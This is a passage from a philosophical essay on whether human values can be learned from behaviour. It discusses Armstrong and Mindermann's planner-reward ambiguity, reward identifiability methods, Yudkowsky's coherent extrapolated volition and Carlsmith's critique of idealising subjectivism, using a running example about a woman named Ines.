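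Asking Ines what she values doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I shouldn't have eaten that", the policy already includes that remark. It was the best remark she could have made if we assume the perfect planner, and the worst if we assume the contrary one.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behaviour it favours, and a learner can often tell two reward functions apart by observing the person in a new environment. If Ines stays in her town, for example, her response to an offer of an effortless move might show whether she loves the town or only dreads moving. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the learner sees. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption.

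### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

For any compatible pair, including the sensible one, a short routine can apply the planner to the reward function to produce Ines's policy. Another short routine can turn that policy into a degenerate pair. For the perfect planner, this second routine only has to return a reward of 1 if an action is the one the policy picks and 0 if it isn't. Both routines stay the same length however complicated Ines is, so a degenerate pair is never much more complex than the sensible one.

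A program that derives the sensible pair from the policy seems to need far more information, because it has to specify which of Ines's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of this effect, which was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a learner that favours simpler pairs will choose a wrong one. Armstrong explained in a talk that the simplest accounts of human behaviour tend to treat every decision as optimal.

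Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse every number in Ines's sensible reward function, cake becomes bad and illness becomes good. We can then build a planner that treats each reward function as her sensible planner would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour as the original, and the program that outputs it is only slightly longer or shorter. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer Ines's values to their opposite. It might slightly favour the pair without the reversals, but the amount would depend on the programming language.

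Somebody could make the sensible pair the simplest by inventing a language in which the single character "0" stands for it, but they would have to know the sensible pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

### How badly a learner could do

Suppose a machine has to decide whether to give Ines more cake, and we judge it by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. One candidate reward function assigns 1 to giving her the cake and −1 to withholding it, and the other reverses these values. Whichever the machine chooses, its regret could be 2, the maximum here. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 under either function, so its regret is 1. No policy can guarantee a regret below 1, which is half the maximum.

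Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Since Ines's behaviour excludes no reward function, the machine can't rule out that this one is hers.

The result concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including bizarre ones, so it doesn't show that a machine would usually do this badly. A machine that assigned a very low probability to a hatred of cake would do much better on average, but it could not have learned that probability from behaviour alone.

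### Does it follow that people have no determinate values?

The theorem implies that a person's reward function cannot be recovered from their behaviour, because the evidence fits every reward function. To conclude that there is also no fact about which function is Ines's, and so that uniqueness is false, we would need a further premise about what makes it true that someone has a particular value.

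If Ines's wanting cake consists entirely in what she does and would do, then two pairs of planner and reward function that agree about all of that are either both true of her or both false, and no reward function is uniquely hers. If her wanting cake consists partly in something else, such as processes in her brain or how eating it feels to her, then one reward function could be hers even if nobody could identify it from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't support either premise. They assume that the person has a reward function from which her planner works, so their proof could hardly show that she has none.

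An example in their appendix shows how facts other than behaviour might matter. A poker player has a very strong hand, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates her chance from his manner and calls because it is below one half. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could read the procedure in her head would know which she wanted.

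The example covers only one hand, and the two versions of the player would behave differently in other hands, so it isn't a case of two people who would always act alike but have different values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading the procedure works only if we know what its parts mean. Nothing in a brain is labelled the way a programmer might label a variable "chance of winning", so brain data also need interpretation.

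Armstrong (2017), in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, makes the stronger claim that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. His example is a machine programmed only to keep pressing the first of two buttons, and to switch between them whenever an outside observer presses a third. Perhaps the machine likes the first button and the observer coerces it into switching, as brain surgery might coerce a person. Perhaps it likes the second and the observer frees it to do as it pleases, or perhaps the observer changes which button it likes.

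This is better evidence of indeterminacy than the theorem is, because we know the machine's whole mechanism and still can't choose between the three descriptions. But there may be no correct choice because the machine is too simple to value anything. Ines, by contrast, can regret the cake, make plans to avoid it and notice when they fail. All such facts together may still leave her values undetermined, but we can't show that with the button machine.

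A participant in the online discussion of Armstrong's essay offered a premise that would complete the argument. He wrote that if an agent was not originally composed of a planner and a reward function, then no way of dividing it into the two is true, though some are useful. This premise is too strong. Nobody assembled Ines from two parts, but her brain might still contain some systems that evaluate outcomes and others that choose actions. Whether it does is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

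### How people understand one another

Armstrong ends the essay by asking how people can say so much about what others want, and about when they are being irrational, if behaviour is compatible with any values at all. One participant in the discussion observed that relationships and markets depend on this ability. Another replied that it works well only between people who are fairly similar.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation and which go beyond a preference for simplicity. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

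*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the tray she did not point at. One tray holds five treats and the other holds two. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. This behaviour is consistent with planning perfectly and preferring fewer treats, but a parent would probably reject that explanation. We readily assume instead that the child wants more treats and can't stop herself from pointing at them.

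How much this agreement matters depends again on what makes a claim about someone's values true. If the shared assumptions are only evidence, people who agree about Ines could all be wrong about her. But the assumptions may be part of what we mean by "wanting" something, in which case Ines wants whatever the best interpretation under those assumptions attributes to her. The degenerate pairs would then be false as well as strange, and her values would be determinate wherever the assumptions lead to a single answer.

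People's shared standards for interpreting behaviour don't always determine what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can alter how people describe their own values. So by shared standards, it may be a fact that Ines prefers cake to starvation, but there may be no fact about whether her second slice was a treat or a lapse of self-control.

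It is also unclear how many assumptions a machine would need. One participant in the discussion thought a few obvious ones would be enough. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this ruled out the contrary planner. But it does so only if we already know that he didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but that vast numbers of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that giving the machine enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The participant still thought simple constraints might be enough, and neither had a proof.

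A slightly wrong assumption can also do harm. Suppose a machine assumes that people are good at getting what they want. Another participant pointed out that if people are unknowingly making some disaster more likely, this machine would conclude that they want the disaster.

### Narrowing the candidates

A learner may not need to identify a single reward function if it can rule out enough of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the true reward. If more than one reward function satisfies every constraint, the true reward is only partially identifiable. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary function from this feasible set and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer that minimises the largest possible error across the set.

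Each constraint includes an assumption about the person's planner. Let d be the reward Ines gets from a second slice minus the reward she gets from declining it, and suppose d lies between −1 and 1. If she chose perfectly when she took the slice, d is at least 0. If her choice may fall short of the best one by up to 0.3, d is at least −0.3. Offering her cake next time then risks a loss of at most 0.3, while withholding it risks a loss of up to 1, so the cautious choice is to offer it. But if her choice may fall short by any amount, d could be anything from −1 to 1. Both options then risk a loss of up to 1, which is the situation Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

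Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a simulated person travelling along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, whose true rewards were set at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program had to estimate, from one demonstration and five comparisons, how much more the person would value always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The reward functions that fitted the evidence gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program used the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice among those reward functions could have been wrong by about 1.64.

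The range includes zero, so the evidence did not even show which way of steering the person preferred. The method's advantage is that it reports this uncertainty, which a single number would hide. The limit of 0.82 still depends on the assumption that the range contains a true answer.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that a learner can infer some of a person's values from that person's other values. Its author, de Font-Reaulx, has never met a certain relative of the French president, but he is confident that the man does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. De Font-Reaulx assumes that the man values his health and believes scorpions would endanger it, so he doesn't need to have seen the man run away from one.

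In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. A learner that records only the 15 would miss the reason for it, and couldn't predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she became immune.

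This structure helps with a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann set aside. Their learner is given what Ines would do in every situation, whereas a real one has only a small sample of her behaviour and must extrapolate. But a program can make these inferences only if it assumes that people value the means to their ends, which is another assumption about planning. De Font-Reaulx supports this assumption with neuroscientific evidence that brains compute expected value. He also takes values to be psychological facts, and defines them by how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it. As with Ines's job offer, this definition gives a single answer only if the person's judgement doesn't depend on how she encounters the outcome.

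False beliefs cause further difficulty. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for a person who smokes only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. The smoker wants cigarettes but would not if he knew the facts, and "his values" could mean either what he wants now or what he would want if informed.

### Different things that "value" can mean

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "human values" a notoriously imprecise term, and note that researchers often make it precise by defining values as preferences. *AI alignment and human reward* (Butlin, 2021) distinguishes several ways people value things. For example, Ines is disposed to choose the cake. She may also desire it but judge on reflection that she would be better off without it. Her brain may assign a value to eating it without her awareness, and she may have learned to value cake because she is innately disposed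 to find food rewarding.

Butlin proposes to assess each of these as a target for AI by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. The innate reward function does fairly well. A life that scored highly on it would probably include food, friendship and little injury, as well as knowledge and skill if, as some psychologists think, people find learning rewarding. But the brain produces its own reward signals, so a life of direct brain stimulation might score just as highly, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good.

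Butlin also doubts that everyone has exactly one innate reward function. Researchers widely accept that the brain uses several systems to learn what is valuable. If these systems use different reward functions, no single one is the person's reward function. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of human psychology, people may have no reward function at all. Uniqueness or representation could therefore fail whatever we conclude from the theorem about planners.

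Sotala adds that wanting something and liking it depend on different neural processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Ines could crave the second slice but hardly enjoy it. He defines values as mental concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling through association with rewards. He gives liking priority over wanting, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He presents this as a preliminary conjecture based on intuition, and it is an example of a normative assumption.

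The ambiguity of the word doesn't make any of these things indeterminate. There could be a precise fact about how much Ines craves cake, another about how much she enjoys it, and another about what she thinks of eating it. But a machine deciding whether to offer her more must choose between them or weigh them against each other, and none of the three facts provides the weights. She may have her own view about which should count, like an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that desire.

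People do sometimes resolve such conflicts by thinking about them. Sotala draws on a psychological theory in which someone with conflicting intuitions considers each side until one begins to feel right. He suggests that the losing intuitions might then weaken, which could affect how the person resolves the next conflict. Ines might therefore reach different values if she considered the same questions in a different order, and Sotala allows that there may be no single correct set.

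## Does coherent extrapolated volition assume a fixed answer?

A machine that can't infer people's values from their behaviour might instead work out what they would want under better conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind is CEV, which Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent AI. Carroll and colleagues classify it as a plan to optimise one correct reward function. Yudkowsky's text partly supports that reading, but much of it concerns what a machine should do when people's wishes don't determine an answer.

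### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who gave him box A would be following his instructions but not helping him get the diamond.

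This case is easy because the better-informed Fred differs from the actual Fred in only one belief. Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and the different people he might become would probably write different AIs. Some of his present wishes still bear on the question. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

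Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that takes information about Fred and returns an account of his volition. A dynamic need not be a good procedure. He points out that someone could use the word for a program that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

### The definition clause by clause

CEV is what humanity would wish for if people had changed in four ways. The simplest change is that they would know more, in which case Fred would ask for box B. They would also think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.

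People would also be more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have grown up farther together. Fred would turn out differently among other people than alone in a padded cell, so the machine has to model how people affect one another.

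Two further clauses limit what the machine does with the results. The first is that it should act where the extrapolation converges, meaning that humanity's possible futures lead to the same wish. If the wish depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the machine should leave the options open and wait. The second is that it should act where different people's wishes cohere. Strong wishes count for more than weak ones, so a minority can outweigh a majority. For example, if 60% of people want something with a strength of 1 and 10% oppose it with a strength of 10, multiplying numbers by strength puts the opposition ahead by 100 to 60.

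The remaining clauses give people some control over the method. The machine should extrapolate their volition as they would wish, so if Fred would not want his hatred to count, the machine should leave it out. It should also interpret the result as people would wish, which Yudkowsky takes to mean that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

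- Spread measures how unpredictable the result is. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, there is no spread. If there is a 30% chance that you will want one, there is.
- Muddle measures self-contradiction. You are muddled about the banana if you would not want it once you had it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find your own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

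Making people better by their own standards can raise or lower the spread in what they would choose. Someone may be torn between moving to Detroit and moving to Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of her would predictably move to Australia. But if she has not decided what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty may affect millions of later choices.

All three measures reduce how much the machine does. They limit its ability to steer humanity towards a particular future more than its ability to prevent one, because steering requires more agreement. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

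When spread and muddle grow too high, the machine leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way instead of guessing. Most methods that infer reward functions have no such response. A Bradley–Terry program, for example, would record Ines's circular preferences as indifference, whereas a machine following Yudkowsky's rules would record them as muddle and refrain from acting.

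Yudkowsky partly withdraws these rules in the same essay. He realises he has been describing CEV both as a lasting arrangement for people to live under and as a way of asking what arrangement they want. He now applies the rules about how much agreement an action needs mainly to the lasting arrangement, because they might make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace. But he keeps the ban on guessing and still wants the machine to leave options open where people's volitions don't converge.

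### Evidence against a fixed function

Yudkowsky does not assume representation, the claim that some function captures what people value. When he argues against giving an AI ten moral principles, he writes human drives as components of a utility function, numbered up to 245, to show how many the ten principles would omit. He then remarks that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so the notation misdescribes people's decisions to some degree.

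Yudkowsky does not assume that the answer is stable either. He calls CEV an "initial dynamic", whose main task is to find out what people would want to replace it with. The replacement could be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. Humanity's volition may also change as people grow up and make more decisions. Revision could still end, however. Yudkowsky guesses that the replacement might contain a bill of rights that binds every later system forever, even if people change their minds.

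The result isn't unique if different starting procedures lead to different stable results, and Yudkowsky allows that they may. Suppose 60% of people want to settle disagreements by counting heads, with a preference strength of 1, while 10% want to weight preferences by strength, with a preference strength of 10, and the rest don't mind. Counting heads gives 60 to 10 in favor of counting heads, while weighting by strength gives 100 to 60 in favor of weighting by strength. Both results are therefore stable, and nobody can use people's wishes to choose between them without first deciding how to add those wishes up. Yudkowsky hopes that one result might obviously stand out as best. If several are acceptable, he is content with any that gives people a good place to live.

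He also doubts that moral questions already have answers for people to discover. He thinks it unlikely that one theory unifies ethics for everyone, so people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If they asked their extrapolated selves, those selves might reply that they knew no other way to answer. He thus partly rejects priority, the claim that people's values are settled before anyone reflects on them.

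Yudkowsky also does not think a machine can make people's wishes agree. He accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the project should fail visibly and safely.

### What the programmers have to settle

CEV still needs enough agreement to act on. Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which more knowledge and thought would remove. He also expects hatreds to cancel out and goodwill to add up. He observes that Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so the two men's wishes reinforce each other. These arguments give reason to hope for agreement, but they aren't evidence of what idealised people would want. *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting moral convergence even under reasonably good conditions, though CEV could operate with much less than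 full agreement.

The programmers also have to choose the starting procedure. As Yudkowsky explains, a machine can't define "wiser" by asking what people would mean by it if they were wiser. It can ask what they would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask those extrapolated people what would count as wiser still. Each round can revise the standard, but the programmers have to supply the first one. They also decide whose wishes to include, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

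If the first procedure finds no agreement, Yudkowsky would allow a limited search for one that does. In his example, the programmers vary how far they extrapolate people and try two orders for the steps. A person he calls the Last Judge could then only approve or reject the result. The limits matter because a programmer who tries enough procedures will probably find one that produces agreement, even if the people themselves don't agree. Yudkowsky would also allow about three attempts at choosing whom to extrapolate if the results for humanity are terrible. Choosing among three options gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.6.

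CEV therefore assumes less than a complete value function. It requires idealised people to agree on some important matters, and their agreement must hold under reasonable changes to the starting procedure if it is to show what humanity wants. People's values can remain unsettled on everything else.

### Does CEV have a privileged reward function?

Carroll and colleagues place CEV under an objective they call "privileged reward". The designer picks one state of mind, θ*, whose evaluations count as correct, and the AI maximises the sum of the rewards that a person in that state would assign. They add in their appendices that CEV fits this objective "in spirit" and is not a practical method. Nobody could reach the ideal state of mind, so their framework would need an extension to handle it properly.

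The classification is right that your idealised self's judgement prevails. If that self would predictably be horrified by what you are about to choose, its horror may override your choice. Carroll and colleagues also object that privileging any state of mind requires a moral choice, and Yudkowsky concedes this when he describes what the programmers have to decide.

It is less accurate about what the machine does. A high spread means there are many possible ideal selves, which may assign different rewards. Suppose promoting cheesecake gains 10 if our future selves value it and loses 2 if they don't. With an 80% chance that they do, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. A machine that maximised the average of the possible reward functions would promote cheesecake, but under Yudkowsky's original rules the machine would only protect it. He also guesses that people would want the machine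 to find a solution that is acceptable across the range of possibilities instead of the best one.

A more elaborate reward function could arguably produce the same caution by penalising interference. Carroll and colleagues prove something close to this. Once a designer has decided how to score whole histories, including people's changing states of mind, an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward function can express that decision, provided its states record the history. But the proof works for any such scoring rule, whatever people value. Like the function that assigns 1 to whatever Ines did, the resulting function can describe behaviour without showing that human values already formed a function.

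### The later version

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference website, keeps the central idea but describes CEV as much too difficult for a first attempt. On this account, the first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, and its developers might agree in advance to try CEV with the second. The idealisation is also slightly different. People would know what the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves better, but the short definition no longer mentions growing up together.

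Arbital's account also distinguishes between partial and total disagreement. If extrapolated people agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. If they seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably extrapolated them badly and should rethink the method. That is sensible, given how many people want to stay alive, but it makes it hard for any result to show that humanity has no common wishes, because the programmers would attribute that result to a faulty method. The account does allow that if every reasonable method failed, we would need a different idea of what it means to help people.

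The AI can help people whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Her preferences run in a circle, as Ines's did, but the AI could give her the topping she would pick from all three, or the one she would enjoy most. It could also let her choose and only make sure the pizza is safe to eat. Or it could predict what she would ask for after learning about the circle. If her answer would depend on how the circle was explained, the AI could use one of the other methods instead. These methods may lead to different toppings, so this kind of help does not require a unique answer.

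Arbital's account does more than the 2004 essay to guard against a selfish majority. Yudkowsky had recognised that most people's volitions might be cruel, but he refused to build in rules to exclude that result. In Arbital's version, the project's contributors, as extrapolated, vote on the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again without the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

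In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one rule for combining people's wishes. Under this rule, representatives bargain on everyone's behalf, and a lottery chooses a dictator if they fail to agree. Cederborg's objection concerns a few people who truly want to harm the rest. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Getting nothing would be better, so the 1% could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating hell. The same wishes could produce a very different future if the bargaining had a different starting point.

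In one respect, Arbital's version is more committed to a fixed answer. It links CEV to a theory of ethics on which "right", as a particular person uses the word at a particular time, names a logical constant identical to that person's extrapolated volition. If Ines's extrapolation had two equally good results, there would be no single constant for her word "right" to name. In 2004 Yudkowsky was already willing to call his own idealised reply "the right answer", but he denied that humanity's CEV had any moral authority and felt no obligation to agree with it. A machine could carry out CEV without relying on the theory.

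### The objection from chaos

Human values develop partly through culture, and culture may be chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting point grow exponentially and soon lead to very different histories. The Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. An error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity being forecast after about 14 Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 7 more. Nobody has established a Lyapunov time for culture, but if it were five years, the first forecast would fail after about 69 years and the more precise one after about 104.

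The machine would also be part of the system it was predicting. Its discoveries would change how people live, and it can't predict a discovery in detail without making it. Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem, in which the output of CEV would help shape the future that the machine was trying to extrapolate. He had not yet worked out how to avoid an infinite regress.

Yudkowsky's allowance for spread, or unpredictability in the extrapolation, answers much of the objection. He says that perfect extrapolation is impossible and that predicting social interaction in detail is probably intractable. He asks only for features of the result that the machine can predict with confidence. It might, for example, be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on some proposal, even if it couldn't identify which people. Forecasters similarly can't predict the weather on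 a particular day thirty years from now but can predict that summer will be warmer than winter. Chaos would therefore reduce the number of matters on which CEV could act, and Yudkowsky accepts that enough of it would leave none, not even emergency measures.

This protection depends on the machine estimating the spread correctly. If its model leaves out some way in which culture could develop, the machine will underestimate the spread and act with too much confidence. Yudkowsky notes that the machine should not simulate people in such detail that the simulations become conscious, but that the simpler models it would have to use might be systematically biased. If they are, many runs could agree closely and still all be wrong.

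### When prediction is not the problem

Yudkowsky's definition of spread covers results that are random, depend on unknown facts, or would take too much computation to work out. These cases differ in whether there is an answer. Suppose we ask what Ines would want after thinking about the job for a year. If her thinking is deterministic and we specify everything that happens to her that year, there is an answer, even if no computer could find it.

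If Ines's choice depends on random physical events, there may be no fact yet about which option she would choose, only a fact about the chances. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes that "no definite answer may exist even in principle". He also wants the extrapolation to be a question of simple fact. The two statements are compatible because a 30% chance that she would choose the city can be a fact for the machine to estimate.

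In other cases, the question is incomplete. Suppose Ines would choose the city if she heard first from her future colleagues, and home if she heard first from her father's doctor. Either way, she would know the same facts by the end of the year. A perfect predictor could give both results with certainty, but what Ines would want if she knew more would still have no answer, because the question leaves out the order in which she would learn. A programmer could give each order a probability of one half and report a spread, but the programmer would have chosen those odds, just like the equal weights on Ines's two sets of scores.

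Leaving options open is reasonable in all these cases, so the machine may not need to tell them apart before it holds back, but it does when it decides what to do next. More computing power can help it find an answer that already exists, but not one that depends on an order nobody has specified. A machine that treats the second case as a difficult calculation will keep refining its forecast of a decision that Ines could simply make.

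## Would better-informed versions of us agree on what to value?

CEV is easiest to defend if idealising subjectivism is true. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, a suitably idealised version of that person would value it. The idealised version might know more, reason better, imagine things more vividly or lack desires that the person disowns. So if the job in the city is good for Ines, it is good because her idealised self would value it. If the job were instead good for her whatever anyone thought of it, a well-informed Ines might recognise this, but her recognising it would not make the job good.

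Idealisation allows people to be wrong about what they value. Ines, for example, might want the job mainly to impress a friend, and lose the desire once she realises this. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, criticises the simpler theory that something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. That theory makes everyone infallible, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

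Idealising subjectivism could also save the idea of a determinate value function. Even if Ines's present preferences are muddled, one function could still capture what her idealised self would want, and value learning would then mean predicting that function. But this works only if she has one idealised self, or if all her possible idealised selves agree.

### Carlsmith's three problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to think it suffers from indeterminacy, circularity and what he calls passivity.

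Carlsmith begins with an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal in a particular place in its code. We could learn the robot's goal by reading the code, without idealising the robot. If we did make it cleverer and better informed, we could check that its goal stayed the same. He assumes that people have no such place in their heads. Nobody can therefore check whether an idealisation has preserved a person's values or replaced them, because the idealisation is supposed to produce those values.

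This leads to indeterminacy. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. If you are an altruist and learn that it would do this to you, does your idealised self read it? Beforehand you might call the change brainwashing, but afterwards you would call it insight. "Full information" doesn't obviously settle the matter, because a mind that knew everything relevant would be nothing like a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He doubts that there is a fact about whether it is right by his standards. He also points out that if the facts we know now can't resolve a conflict between two things we value for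 their own sake, the remaining facts may not either.

Circularity arises when we let the person choose the procedure. We could use the procedure Ines favours now, but she may be torn between several. This would also make her opinions about procedures infallible, although idealising was meant to allow for mistakes. Some people might favour a procedure that fixed their present beliefs permanently and gave them no new information. We could instead ask an idealised Ines, but we would first have to choose how to idealise her, as with Yudkowsky's "wiser". Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure would rule out few procedures. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to pursue paperclips.

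Adding more checks doesn't create a natural stopping point. If ten copies of Ines think for a thousand years and another ten review every step, one can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies and who checks the reviewers' work.

The problem of passivity arises from the idealised person's own point of view. Suppose Ines should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. If she then becomes fully informed and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do now, but she would try to do what she should. She has no more information to find, so she has to decide. Carlsmith concedes that this loop doesn't affect theories based on desires, because desires can arise without a decision. But if Ines's desires conflicted, she would still have to choose between them.

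Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing. Ines can treat her hypothetical selves as advisers and trust some more than others, but none of them has authority over her unless she grants it. Even if every procedure turned her into the same villain, she could reject that villain's values. Carlsmith admits he can't fully explain how a choice that follows no prior standard could avoid being arbitrary.

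His argument challenges priority but doesn't refute it. He allows that some people, or even everyone, may already be committed to a way of working out their values that leads to one answer. He guesses that reflective people would diverge a good deal, but considers this an empirical question.

### How the order of reflection can matter

Ines's conclusion could depend on which argument she hears first. Suppose she is considering the view that duties to family come before personal ambitions, and her support for it starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A moves her support halfway to 1, and argument B moves it halfway to 0. After hearing both, she ends at 0.375 if A came first and 0.625 if B did.

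| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

If Ines accepts the view whenever her support is above 0.5, she rejects it in the first case and accepts it in the second. Going over the arguments again needn't settle her verdict. If she keeps alternating between them, her support ends up cycling between one third, just after she considers B, and two thirds, just after she considers A. The effect of her starting point fades, but her verdict still depends on which argument she considered last.

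The effect depends on how Ines responds to arguments. Suppose instead that A multiplies her odds by 3 and B divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, A alone still takes her to 0.75 and B alone to 0.25, but the two together return her to 0.5 in either order. Bayes' theorem works this way for two pieces of evidence that each have a fixed weight. She could therefore avoid the effect if she treated the arguments as evidence about something already true. If the arguments help form what she cares about, the theorem doesn't determine how far each should move her.

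These numbers are an illustration, not evidence about people. Surveys that find question-order effects record only quick answers, which might change on reflection. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in different orders, let them discuss the arguments for months, and tell them about the other order. It would then measure whether the groups' views had moved closer together. If they had, that would be some support for convergence under ideal reflection, though a few months of discussion falls far short of that ideal. A lasting gap would show that order matters for some people, but forgetting or fatigue might have caused it, and idealisation would remove both.

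### Can one person know what every life would be like?

Philosophers have long debated full-information accounts of well-being, on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she knew what each option would be like. Sobel, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two pleasures by the preferences of people acquainted with both.

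Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her. Sobel gave the example of a first kiss. A person couldn't compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing them in turn, because after a few she could no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone. Rosati objected that what a life is like depends partly on who is living it, so there may be no single perspective from which a person can appreciate all her possible lives and compare them.

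Ines faces the same difficulty. If she spends ten years caring for her father, she can't also know what it's like to leave him and arrive in the city at thirty. An adviser who remembered both lives would have been changed by each, and her preference might differ from those of both the Ines who stayed and the Ines who left.

In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) describes a reply that assesses each life separately, by how strong the person's desires are in that life and how far it satisfies them, and then compares the results. No one has to hold all the lives in mind at once, but the comparison requires a common scale for the strength of desires in different lives. Ines might want different things in the city and want everything more intensely there, and someone would have to decide whether that intensity should count in the city's favour.

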